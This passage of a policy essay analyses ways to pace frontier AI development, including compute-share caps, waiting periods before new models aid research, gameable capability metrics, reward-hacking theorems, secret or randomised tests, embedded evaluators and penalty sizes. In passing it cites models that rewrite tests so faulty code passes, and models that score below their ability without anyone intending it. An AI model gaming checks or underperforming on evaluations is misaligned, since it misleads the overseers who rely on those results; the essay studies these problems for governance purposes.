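3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of around 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to appear.
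4. **Audit.** An outside auditor with access to the records checks the disclosure.

Their example shows how a company's compute might look before and after.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The plan doesn't need a benchmark. The company has to respect the cap whether its models are ahead or behind, so it gains nothing by scoring badly. According to the United Nations' brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), the amount of compute and how it is divided between uses are also among the few things about AI development that outsiders can verify today or soon.

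In a blog version of the plan published the next day, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any given detail. They also say a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more durable.

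The delay is limited, probably because a cap on the share of compute spent on capabilities work slows the growth of that work without stopping it. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and spends 66 of them on capabilities work. A 15% cap cuts this to 15. If the company's total compute triples every year, the cap allows 45 units after one year and 135 after two. Capabilities work returns to 66 units after about 16 months, though this is still far less than the company would have done without the cap.

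Capping capabilities work at a share of total compute also gives the company a reason to get bigger. If it doubles its compute from 100 units to 200 to serve more customers, a 15% cap lets it spend 30 units on capabilities work instead of 15. This is within the rules, and Dean and Larsen want the company to serve more customers. A cap set in units would avoid the effect, but somebody would have to choose the number for each company.

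### How much error a cap can tolerate

Dean and Larsen think their basic method of logging and disclosure would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even if companies were under significant pressure to evade the system, though this is an estimate for a system nobody has built yet.

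The same error matters more as the cap gets tighter. If the 6% is a share of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 66% for capabilities work might really be using 72%, which changes little. Under a 15% cap, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If total compute triples every year, an extra 40% equals about four months of growth, so an error of this size would noticeably weaken the cap but leave most of its effect.

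Dean and Larsen list three ways a disclosure could still go wrong: executives could lie, staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge, and the figures could suffer from Goodhart's law. They warn that in the cases that worry them most, the Goodhart effect "can happen without explicit deception", for instance when a company misjudges which work counts as capabilities work. They suggest that companies state in each report that they are not doing the specific things that would make its figures misleading.

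They also want companies to publish the figures where false statements are punished. The safety framework that SB 53 requires would be a start, and financial disclosures would be better. A chief executive who had to sign the figures would want to be sure they were right, and would probably order internal checks that no outsider could carry out.

### Which work counts as capabilities research

Applying the cap requires judging what a piece of work is for, rather than how capable a model is. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three requirements for such a definition. Cutting the compute spent on capabilities activities has to slow AI progress substantially, and it has to do so even if companies change or relabel their work to escape the definition. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how the definition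 applies to a given activity, even if they disagree about how much that activity contributes to AI progress.

They point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, meets all three. They reject it because companies could not shift compute into safety research, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exempt some kinds of work, but would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let capabilities work go uncounted. They are also willing to ignore anything that uses very little compute, however it is classified.

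A team might train a model to stop cheating on programming tasks, so that it fixes faulty code instead of rewriting the tests to make the code pass. This is safety research because it makes the model more honest, but it also makes the model a better programmer, which helps the company build its next model. Dean and Larsen's plan would count all of the project's compute as capabilities work, because that category includes anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

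Suppose the safety project takes 3% of the company's compute, and the company already uses 14% for ordinary capabilities research under a 15% cap. The total is 17%, so the company has to cut two percentage points. It might cut the safety project, which is the main drawback of over-counting. A project that improves both safety and capability uses up as much of the allowance as one that improves only capability, so the cap gives the company no reason to prefer the project that also improves safety.

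Under-counting seems worse, though. If the project were exempt, the company would keep its 14% and add the 3%, and other teams would soon notice that describing their work as safety research gave them more chips. Suppose ten disputed projects each take 1% of the company's compute, and six of them speed up AI progress. Counting all ten would wrongly restrict four points of harmless work, while exempting all ten would let a company at the 15% cap use 21%. Regulators could offset over-counting by raising the cap a little, but they couldn't offset under-counting by lowering it, because the exempt category would grow as companies learned to use it.

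In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) suggests that compute for safety research could come from customers' share instead of from capability research. In the economic model, a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator tries to lower the total risk of catastrophe without taking too much from customers or delaying AI too long. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. Among the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

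These percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured. But if Gan is right, some of the classification problem becomes easier, because an auditor can distinguish customer use from research more easily than safety research from capability research. Research that advances both safety and capability is a problem in this model too. Gan finds that committing in advance to a fixed safety share has little downside unless safety work also advances capability.

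### Capability returns as a condition

Lifland (2026) distinguishes unconditional from conditional pacing in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, an essay from the same group as Dean and Larsen's plan. A 10% cap on research compute throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would be unconditional. A conditional cap would apply only when a risk assessment or capability threshold triggered it, so it might bind one company and not another, or the same company one week and not the next.

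Conditional plans are easier for companies to accept, because a company gives up nothing until there is a specific reason. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes moving resources away from automated AI research only once that research passes a threshold that signals severe risk. Somebody would have to decide when a company had passed the threshold. Anthropic has adjusted its own threshold for automated research twice this year and still finds it hard to apply.

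In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had earlier suggested adjusting each company's permitted share of research compute according to a capability index such as Epoch AI's. This would have the advantage of setting tighter limits for companies with more dangerous models, but it would also bring back the incentives of a ceiling rule, because a company could gain research compute by publishing a lower score. A flat cap is cruder but gives companies no such reason to care about their scores.

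### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

Amodei's proposed speed limit would restrict time instead of compute. Under the law he wants, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later frontier models, and a regulator could extend the wait. He worries about what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help or understanding. He doesn't think today's models can do this, but he expects they could in the near future.

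Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model during that time for research intended to make future models more capable, though the model can still work on security and safety. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the longer wait Amodei recommends for everyone, and presents the difference as a sign of the pressure investors put on AI companies to keep up in the race. Amodei answers that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

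How much a wait slows a company depends on how often it finishes new models. If it finishes one every 60 days, a 14-day wait means its researchers can keep working but must use the previous model 23% of the time. With a 60-day wait, they can also keep working, but they are always one model behind.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers keep using the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei argued in his first essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting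 periods would not delay ASI by that long.

On these estimates, a 15% cap on research compute would cause a delay nearly three times as long as a 60-day wait would. The comparison is rough, because both numbers depend on guesses about how AI will speed up research, and the people who produced the estimates favour slowing down. Still, it makes sense that losing most of their chips would slow researchers more than having to use an older model.

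A waiting period also gives staff and outside evaluators time to study a new model before it helps shape the next one, which might let them catch a serious flaw before it spreads. Anthropic has already delayed the full internal use of one frontier model while it did further testing and improved its monitoring, according to InfoQ. But a 14-day rule adds nothing if a company would have spent two weeks on such work anyway.

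Verifying a waiting period also takes more than checking dates. Lifland points out that an auditor would have to make sure that no internal job was running the restricted model, and to be certain would have to account for all of the company's compute. The exemption for safety work also brings back the borderline case. If the new model spends its first 14 days helping the team that stops models from cheating at programming, it is improving a later model's capabilities while doing safety research.

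### What "advances the frontier" means

Anthropic's wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law only to one that is significantly more capable. Both conditions require comparing capabilities. Parekh (2026) compares the two versions in a newsletter post, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, and InfoQ describes both in some detail, but neither account mentions a benchmark, an index or a margin for deciding whether a model qualifies, or anyone outside Anthropic who would decide. Anthropic therefore seems to make that decision itself during the trial. Parekh adds that Amodei calls the company's steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

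Anthropic could reach different answers about whether the same model has to wait. Suppose that in December 2026 it finishes a model that scores 181 on AECI, its composite index. That score is higher than that of the best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, but lower than those of Anthropic's unreleased models from September and November. The new model advances the frontier and has to wait if only released models count, but not if unreleased ones count too.

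The second answer is probably more sensible here, since Anthropic's researchers already have a stronger model. But suppose the new model scores 185, just below the November model, because it is worse at mathematics and better at designing AI experiments. Its overall score doesn't advance the frontier, but it is exactly the kind of model the wait is meant for. Anthropic also doesn't know how rivals' private models would score, so in practice it has to compare a new model with its own best one or with what others have released.

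Anthropic could avoid most of this by making every new model wait, whatever its score. Westover and Sheffield's reason for over-counting applies here too. The extra waits would do little harm, because the company would seldom want to use a model for research if it were no better than the ones it already had. The exceptions are cheaper or faster models, which can speed up research without being more capable. Anthropic would still have to say what counts as a new model and when its training is over, since developers keep adjusting their models after they start using them. Those decisions also take judgement, but they don't depend on a capability score.

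## Whether a published metric must stop binding

Lead rules, ceiling rules and Anthropic's 14-day wait all depend on comparing capabilities, and a developer that promises to hold back has to know what counts. It is tempting to conclude that no published metric can restrain a developer for long. A metric binds when complying with it makes a developer forgo capability that it would otherwise have built. The argument that a published metric must stop binding has four premises:

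1. The metric tracks dangerous capability imperfectly.
2. The developer gains from capability that the metric misses.
3. The developer knows the metric and can act on the gap.
4. Acting on the gap costs the developer less than real restraint would.

The developer will therefore act on the gap instead of holding back, and the metric does not bind.

As it stands, the argument is invalid. The premises give the developer a reason to game the metric, but they don't show that gaming gets back everything the developer would otherwise give up.

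### A target can still bind

Suppose the law limits lorries to 40 tonnes, and a haulier has enough orders to load each one to 50. The haulier loads every lorry to exactly 40. The limit has become a target, and an inspector can no longer tell from a lorry's weight how much the haulier wanted to carry. But each lorry still carries ten tonnes less than it would without the limit. The limit would stop binding only if the haulier could carry the other ten tonnes without their being counted, such as in a trailer the law didn't cover.

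Under Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. That is a problem for anyone who uses benchmark scores to assess a model, but it doesn't follow that a limit tied to those scores has no effect on the developer.

Binding is also a matter of degree. Suppose a developer's true capability would reach 170 without a ceiling and 160 if it complied honestly, and that gaming gets it to 166. The ceiling still lowers its capability by four points, compared with ten under honest compliance. For the metric not to bind at all, the fourth premise would have to be the much stronger claim that the developer could recover nearly all the lost capability using few resources.

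A metric can also bind without improving safety. In the multitask example, a cap could reduce total capability but leave the danger unchanged because the developer moved into more dangerous untracked work.

### How well the premises hold up

Few would dispute that metrics track dangerous capability imperfectly. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, goes further and argues that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. Test scores may be more like the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. If capability indexes work like this, equal margins under a lead rule could mean very different leads, as in the earlier example of exam scores. A ceiling rule requires less of the scale, which only has to place the more dangerous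 models above the line.

Capability that the metric misses supports the argument only if it is both valuable to the developer and dangerous. Public benchmarks miss much specialised accounting skill, which customers pay for but which poses little danger. Few customers will pay for help with biological weapons, though many will pay for the general biology skills that such help requires. The premise is strongest for judgement in AI research, which is valuable, potentially dangerous and hard to test.

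A developer can game a published metric only if it can change the score without changing the capability. This is easy for pretraining loss, which a developer can raise on purpose, and harder for a broad index of finished models. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post about OpenAI's proposal, thinks restricting the creation of models that are too capable is a bad way to pace AI whatever the metric. He would rather cap compute or, failing that, delay deployment. Manheim would start with a full stop to training until developers agree on rules. Both are giving opinions about policy, and neither measured how far a developer could change the score without changing the capability.

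Gaming is easier than restraint mainly for a developer just above the limit, as the earlier example of published points showed. The same ceiling could therefore fail to bind that developer but still bind one far above it. Developers will probably also find easier ways to game the metric with practice. The premises support the conclusion that a published metric tends to bind less over time, but not that it must stop binding.

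### What the theorems on reward hacking prove

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a result about reinforcement learning that seems to support the stronger conclusion. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores an agent's behaviour, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they train the agent on a proxy reward. A proxy and the true reward are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The agent could then increase its proxy reward while reducing its true reward by switching from one of those policies to the other.

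In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

This changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, earns 0.5 on average under either reward. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders, so even the good proxy is hackable.

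Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. A proxy and a true reward are unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that can choose actions with any probabilities) only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case. A constant proxy is useless, and one that ranks all policies correctly is as hard to find as the true reward, so any useful proxy that is easier to find can be hacked.

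The proof is short for policies that can depend on everything the agent has done so far. If the two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best by both, and another is worst by both. An agent can mix them by following the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Suppose a third policy is as good as a 60% mixture by the proxy, but only as good as a 40% mixture by the true reward. A 50% mixture is then worse than the third policy by the proxy but better by the true reward, which makes the pair hackable. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

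The result depends on which policies are available. Skalse and colleagues found that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if there are only finitely many. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each possible action. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because infinitely many remain and they still vary in every direction.

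The exception for finite sets is of little use to a regulator who can't measure danger directly, even if it covers an AI developer choosing among a limited number of projects. The proof constructs the safe proxy by adjusting the true reward until two policies tie, so a regulator using this method would need to know the true reward first.

The theorem only partly applies to a limit. It shows that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies differently, but it doesn't show that anyone will find such a pair, and Skalse and colleagues stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A limit can also work without ranking models correctly. Suppose model A scores 120 and model B scores 130, but A is the more dangerous of the two. If both are safe enough, a ceiling at 140 works even though the metric ranks them wrongly. The ceiling fails if any model below it is too dangerous.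 A lower ceiling makes that less likely but stops more harmless models.

The theorem also doesn't address the cost of gaming, so although it supports the first premise, it leaves the fourth open. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by restricting the available policies or limiting how hard the agent optimises. A cap on research compute is roughly the second kind of measure, applied to a company.

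### Giving less weight to data that people can game

A regulator who can't find a perfect metric can still decide how much should depend on an imperfect one. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much weight a decision-maker should give to data that people alter for their own benefit. In their model, each person has a natural value, which the decision-maker wants to know, and a gaming ability. The decision is a constant plus the observed data multiplied by a weight, β, and people respond like this:

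observed data = natural value + m × β × gaming ability

The number m is how easy the data are to manipulate. People game more when more depends on the data.

In the worked example, m is 1, and natural values and gaming ability vary equally and independently. A naive decision-maker who studied the data before anyone had a reason to game them would use a weight of 1. People would then start gaming, and the weight that best fits the new data would be 0.5. If the decision-maker switched to 0.5, people would game less, and the best fit would be 0.8. The adjustments settle at about 0.68, where the weight best fits the data it produces.

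Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the best weight is even lower, about 0.59 in this example. The errors below follow from their formula and are given as a share of the error from ignoring the data.

| Weight on the data | Error from responding too little | Error from gaming | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

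Trusting the data completely is as bad as ignoring them. The best weight, 0.59, is also hard to stick to. People game less at that weight, so the data become more reliable, and a weight of 0.74 would then fit them best. But a decision-maker who switched to 0.74 would bring the gaming back.

This is an argument against sudden thresholds in restraint commitments. Suppose a rule cuts a developer's research compute from 30% of its total to 15% as soon as its model scores above 160. Hiding two points could then preserve 15 percentage points of compute. If the allowance instead fell steadily between scores of 150 and 170, hiding two points would preserve only 1.5 percentage points. But every developer in that range would have some reason to hide a little.

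Frankel and Kartik also suggest relying less on whichever data are easiest to manipulate. A credit score, for example, should give relatively more weight to the length of someone's credit history than to their current borrowing if the history is harder to change. A regulator could likewise put more weight on scores from an outside tester than on those from the developer's own tests.

Their result covers only rules in which the decision changes in proportion to the data, so a regulator can't use it to decide where to put a ceiling. It also depends on people differing in how much they game. If every developer hid exactly five points, a regulator could add five. The advice reverses if the decision-maker cares enough about gaming ability itself (more than about 38% of the total, in an example like this one). That could matter if a model's skill at hiding its abilities is part of the danger.

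### Keeping the scoring rule secret

A regulator could also attack the third premise by not telling developers exactly what counts. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which parts the examiners would test.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when keeping a pay formula secret helps an employer. In their model, an employee does two tasks, and only the employee knows which one is easier. The employer wants effort on both. If the pay formula is known and proportional to results, no menu of contracts gets both types of employee to work on both tasks. The employer can instead choose at random between two formulas, each favouring a different task, and reveal the choice only after the work is done. An employee who dislikes risk will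 then work on both tasks as insurance.

Their equations show how much depends on this dislike of risk. Suppose the harder task takes the employee 20% more effort per unit, and the employer flips a coin and pays only for the task that comes up.

| Employee's risk aversion | Work on the easier task | Work on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

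An employer who randomizes the pay formula must pay the employee more to make up for the risk. Ederer and colleagues proved that a known formula is better if the employer already knows which task is easier, if the employee isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer doesn't much need both tasks done.

Developers have the private knowledge that makes secrecy useful, since they know which abilities they can improve without changing a benchmark score. Regulators have good reason to want restraint in every field, because one very dangerous ability could be enough to cause a catastrophe. It is less clear that a large company is risk-averse when its investors can diversify.

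A large enough penalty can have the same effect. Suppose going over a limit in science is worth $100 million to a developer, and restraint costs it $150 million. If only coding counts, the developer can go over in science for free. If a coin flip determines whether coding or science counts, the expected cost is $75 million, and a developer that doesn't mind risk still goes over. It would stay under the limit if restraint cost more than $200 million, and a risk-averse developer would do so at a lower cost.

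The US Federal Reserve long kept the details of its stress test models private. The annual test estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis, and the result affects how much capital the bank must hold. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a post on a Duke University website, quotes the explanation that Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, gave in 2016: "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system". Banks could take on more of the risks that the models missed.

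Secrecy can also discourage useful activity. Leitner and Williams (2023) show in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that banks may avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing a test they can't predict. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier, but revealing part of its model can still be better. An AI developer that didn't know what counted might similarly hold back a harmless medical model.

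The banks also objected on grounds of fairness, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. In a joint letter, SIFMA (2026) and other groups argued that the law requires the Fed to disclose its models and invite comment because the test imposes binding requirements. The banks had an obvious interest in knowing the models, but the principle is reasonable. The Federal Reserve (2025) had by then proposed publishing each model's equations, variables and coefficients. It adopted the reforms by six votes to one in September 2026, according to a Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the test.

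The Fed's experience shows that a regulator can keep a metric partly secret for years, but that pressure to publish it grows when the result has legal force. A secret test for AI developers would probably face similar pressure.

### Held-out tests, rotating tests and random draws

A regulator doesn't have to hide everything. It could publish the subjects and the limits while keeping the questions secret, change the questions regularly, or decide which tests to use only after the developer has finished training.

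| Design | What a developer could still exploit | Cost to public accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, with secret questions | Subjects that the test leaves out | Outsiders can't look for faulty or unfair questions |
| Rotating test, with new questions each round | Subjects that every round leaves out | Outsiders can check old questions, but only after the decision |
| Random draw from a published list of tests | Abilities that no test on the list measures | Anyone can check the tests, but equally capable models may get different results |

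Held-out questions stop a developer from training a model to fail on particular items, but not from neglecting a whole subject that it knows will count. They are also hard to keep secret if the tester has to run them on the developer's computers, where the developer can record them.

A rotating test limits the damage from such a leak, and the tester can publish each set after use. But each set will be slightly easier or harder than the last. If a new set is three points harder, a model that would have scored 162 on the old one scores 159 and falls below a ceiling of 160. The tester can correct for this by giving both sets to some older models, though the correction will also have errors.

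Drawing tests at random requires the least secrecy. Suppose a regulator publishes tests in 20 fields and draws four of them after training ends. If a developer has gone over the limit in one field, the draw has a 20% chance of including it. The chance of including at least one such field rises to 72% if the developer has gone over in five fields, and 96% if it has gone over in ten. Random draws therefore work well against a developer that spreads its effort across many fields, but poorly against one that concentrates on a single dangerous ability. A developer that finishes six models a year, each over the limit in one field, would have a 26% chance of escaping every draw.

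The regulator can hold the draw in public, so nobody has to trust it to choose fairly. The developer must hand over a final version of the model before the draw, or it could adjust the model after seeing the result. Companies under a lead rule would also need the same draw, since otherwise one might be tested on coding and another on science.

None of these designs prevents weak elicitation. A developer that runs every test itself can lower all of its scores by giving the model poor tools and a small token budget, even if it doesn't know which scores count.

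Ederer and colleagues also considered an employer who sees the results before deciding which task to reward more. Deciding afterward encourages balanced work at least as well as a coin flip does. The AI equivalent would be a regulator who looked at a finished model and then tested it where it seemed strongest. That would be hard to game, but it would give officials a lot of power to single out a company. A fixed rule can have much the same effect without giving officials that discretion.

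### When any one test can trigger restraint

Such a rule would set a limit in each field and require restraint if a model exceeded any of them. Suppose a model scores 150 in nine fields and 190 in a tenth. Its average of 154 stays under a ceiling of 160, but a limit of 160 in each field would trigger restraint. The developer could no longer offset a high score in one field with low scores elsewhere. Only what none of the tests measures would remain untracked. Kaplan's set of measures would close more gaps if it worked this way.

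The Fed's new stress test does something similar on a small scale. 鲍 reports that banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year and that the larger loss will count, so a bank can't pass by protecting itself against only one.

Using more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly triggering restraint, the chance that at least one of ten independent tests does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 tests, it is about 64%. These chances would be lower if the tests tended to err together.

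A regulator can reduce false alarms, but it will usually miss dangerous models more often as a result. Suppose the limit is 160 in each of ten fields, and about two thirds of test results fall within three points of a model's true ability. Restraint should then start at a measured score of 164.9 to keep the false alarm rate at 5% per test for a model exactly at the limit. The table compares some alternatives. The last column is for a model whose true ability is 166 in one field and far below the limit in the others.

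| What triggers restraint | False alarms for a model exactly at all ten limits | Chance of catching the model at 166 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one score above 164.9 | 40% | 64% |
| Any one score above 167.7 | 5% | 28% |
| Any two scores above 164.9 | 9% | almost none |
| Any one score above 164.9, and again on a retest | 2.5% | 41% |

If a commitment takes effect only when a model scores high in two fields, a developer can go as far as it likes in one field without triggering it. Retesting is better than raising the threshold because it produces fewer false alarms and is more likely to catch a dangerous model. The retest needs new questions and a careful set-up, because a fault that affected the first result could easily affect the second.

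The 40% figure applies to a model that sits exactly at every limit, where a developer that treats the limits as targets would want it to be. If the model's true ability were three points lower in every field, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 4%. Noisy tests therefore give developers a reason to keep their models some distance below the limits. This makes the limits bind more tightly, but it also holds back some harmless capability.

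Adding a test is worthwhile only if it covers something new. An eleventh test that measured almost the same ability as an existing one, but with independent errors, would raise the false-alarm rate from 40% to 43% and leave the untracked area almost unchanged.

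## Outside verification, penalties and judgement

If a company runs the tests itself, a commitment tied to their results depends on the company's honesty, however good the tests are. The commitment is binding only if outsiders have a good chance of discovering a breach and the penalty outweighs what the company gains from it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These evaluators work alongside the company's staff. Amodei wants them to check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

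A team from METR had started by October 15, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees had company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but that Anthropic could require some redactions.

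METR had already examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that outsiders could not have known about. The private version was less certain that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. METR suggested that "roughly two"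 would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording may have been accurate, but doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's own policy, so the wording left readers more confident than the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but calls it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold.

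Even with this much access, METR could not get a precise result from an imprecise measure. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on its internal index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make later growth look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

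### Which kinds of gaming they could see

Embedded evaluators could catch most forms of under-reporting if they had the test logs and could run tests themselves. They could compare the token budget in an official test with the budget staff use for real work, ask for unpublished results, and check which version of a model was tested. They would also know about models the company had not released.

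Outside evaluators could do less about a developer that shifts its effort to untracked capabilities. They would probably notice the shift, but it would not break a rule that covers only tracked capabilities. They would also miss most lobbying over which tests count, because it happens in committees and legislatures. They may also be fooled if a model does worse on tests than it could without anyone at the company intending it.

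Lead rules that cover internal models are even harder to verify, because someone must know the private scores of at least two competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but no embedded evaluator could compare two companies' unreleased models. The evaluators at each company could send that company's scores to a trusted third party, which would announce only whether the lead exceeded the margin. Both teams would have to run the same tests in the same way.

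### Who pays them and who can dismiss them

Anthropic's promise applies only to Anthropic. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, asks for something looser. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. The accord says that companies with frontier models should have four layers of oversight:

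1. internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment
2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The external auditor assesses whether the controls work, which could include whether the company tests its models thoroughly. But the accord doesn't promise auditors desks or employee-like access, and it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the arrangement as "police yourselves".

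Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow task and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter professional standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

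Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, under threat of heavy fines. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic's evaluators have only the access Anthropic chooses to give them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

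Payment is also a problem, though perhaps a smaller one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

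METR took no payment for its assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Donations can create similar but weaker ties. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, had no revenue directly from AI developers in 2025, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Karpf also points to salaries. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who works alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one.

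Banks also pay for much of their own supervision through compulsory fees, so company funding doesn't by itself make supervision fail. Letting the company choose or replace its supervisor is more dangerous. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide switched its bank to a regulator that had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that regulator after the financial crisis.

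Legal power isn't enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough.

METR has at least shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated R&D. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. But METR had no power to delay the model, so Gyges is more persuasive about METR's authority than about its willingness to criticise.

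### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer would gain G by breaking a restraint commitment, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty is F. A developer that cares only about money complies when

p × F ≥ G

If the gain (G) is $400 million and the chance of detection (p) is 50%, the penalty (F) has to be at least $800 million. This assumes the developer keeps the gain even if caught. If a regulator can also take the gain away, the condition becomes F ≥ G × (1 − p) ÷ p, and a smaller penalty is enough.

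| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the developer keeps the gain | Penalty needed if it also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 25% | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
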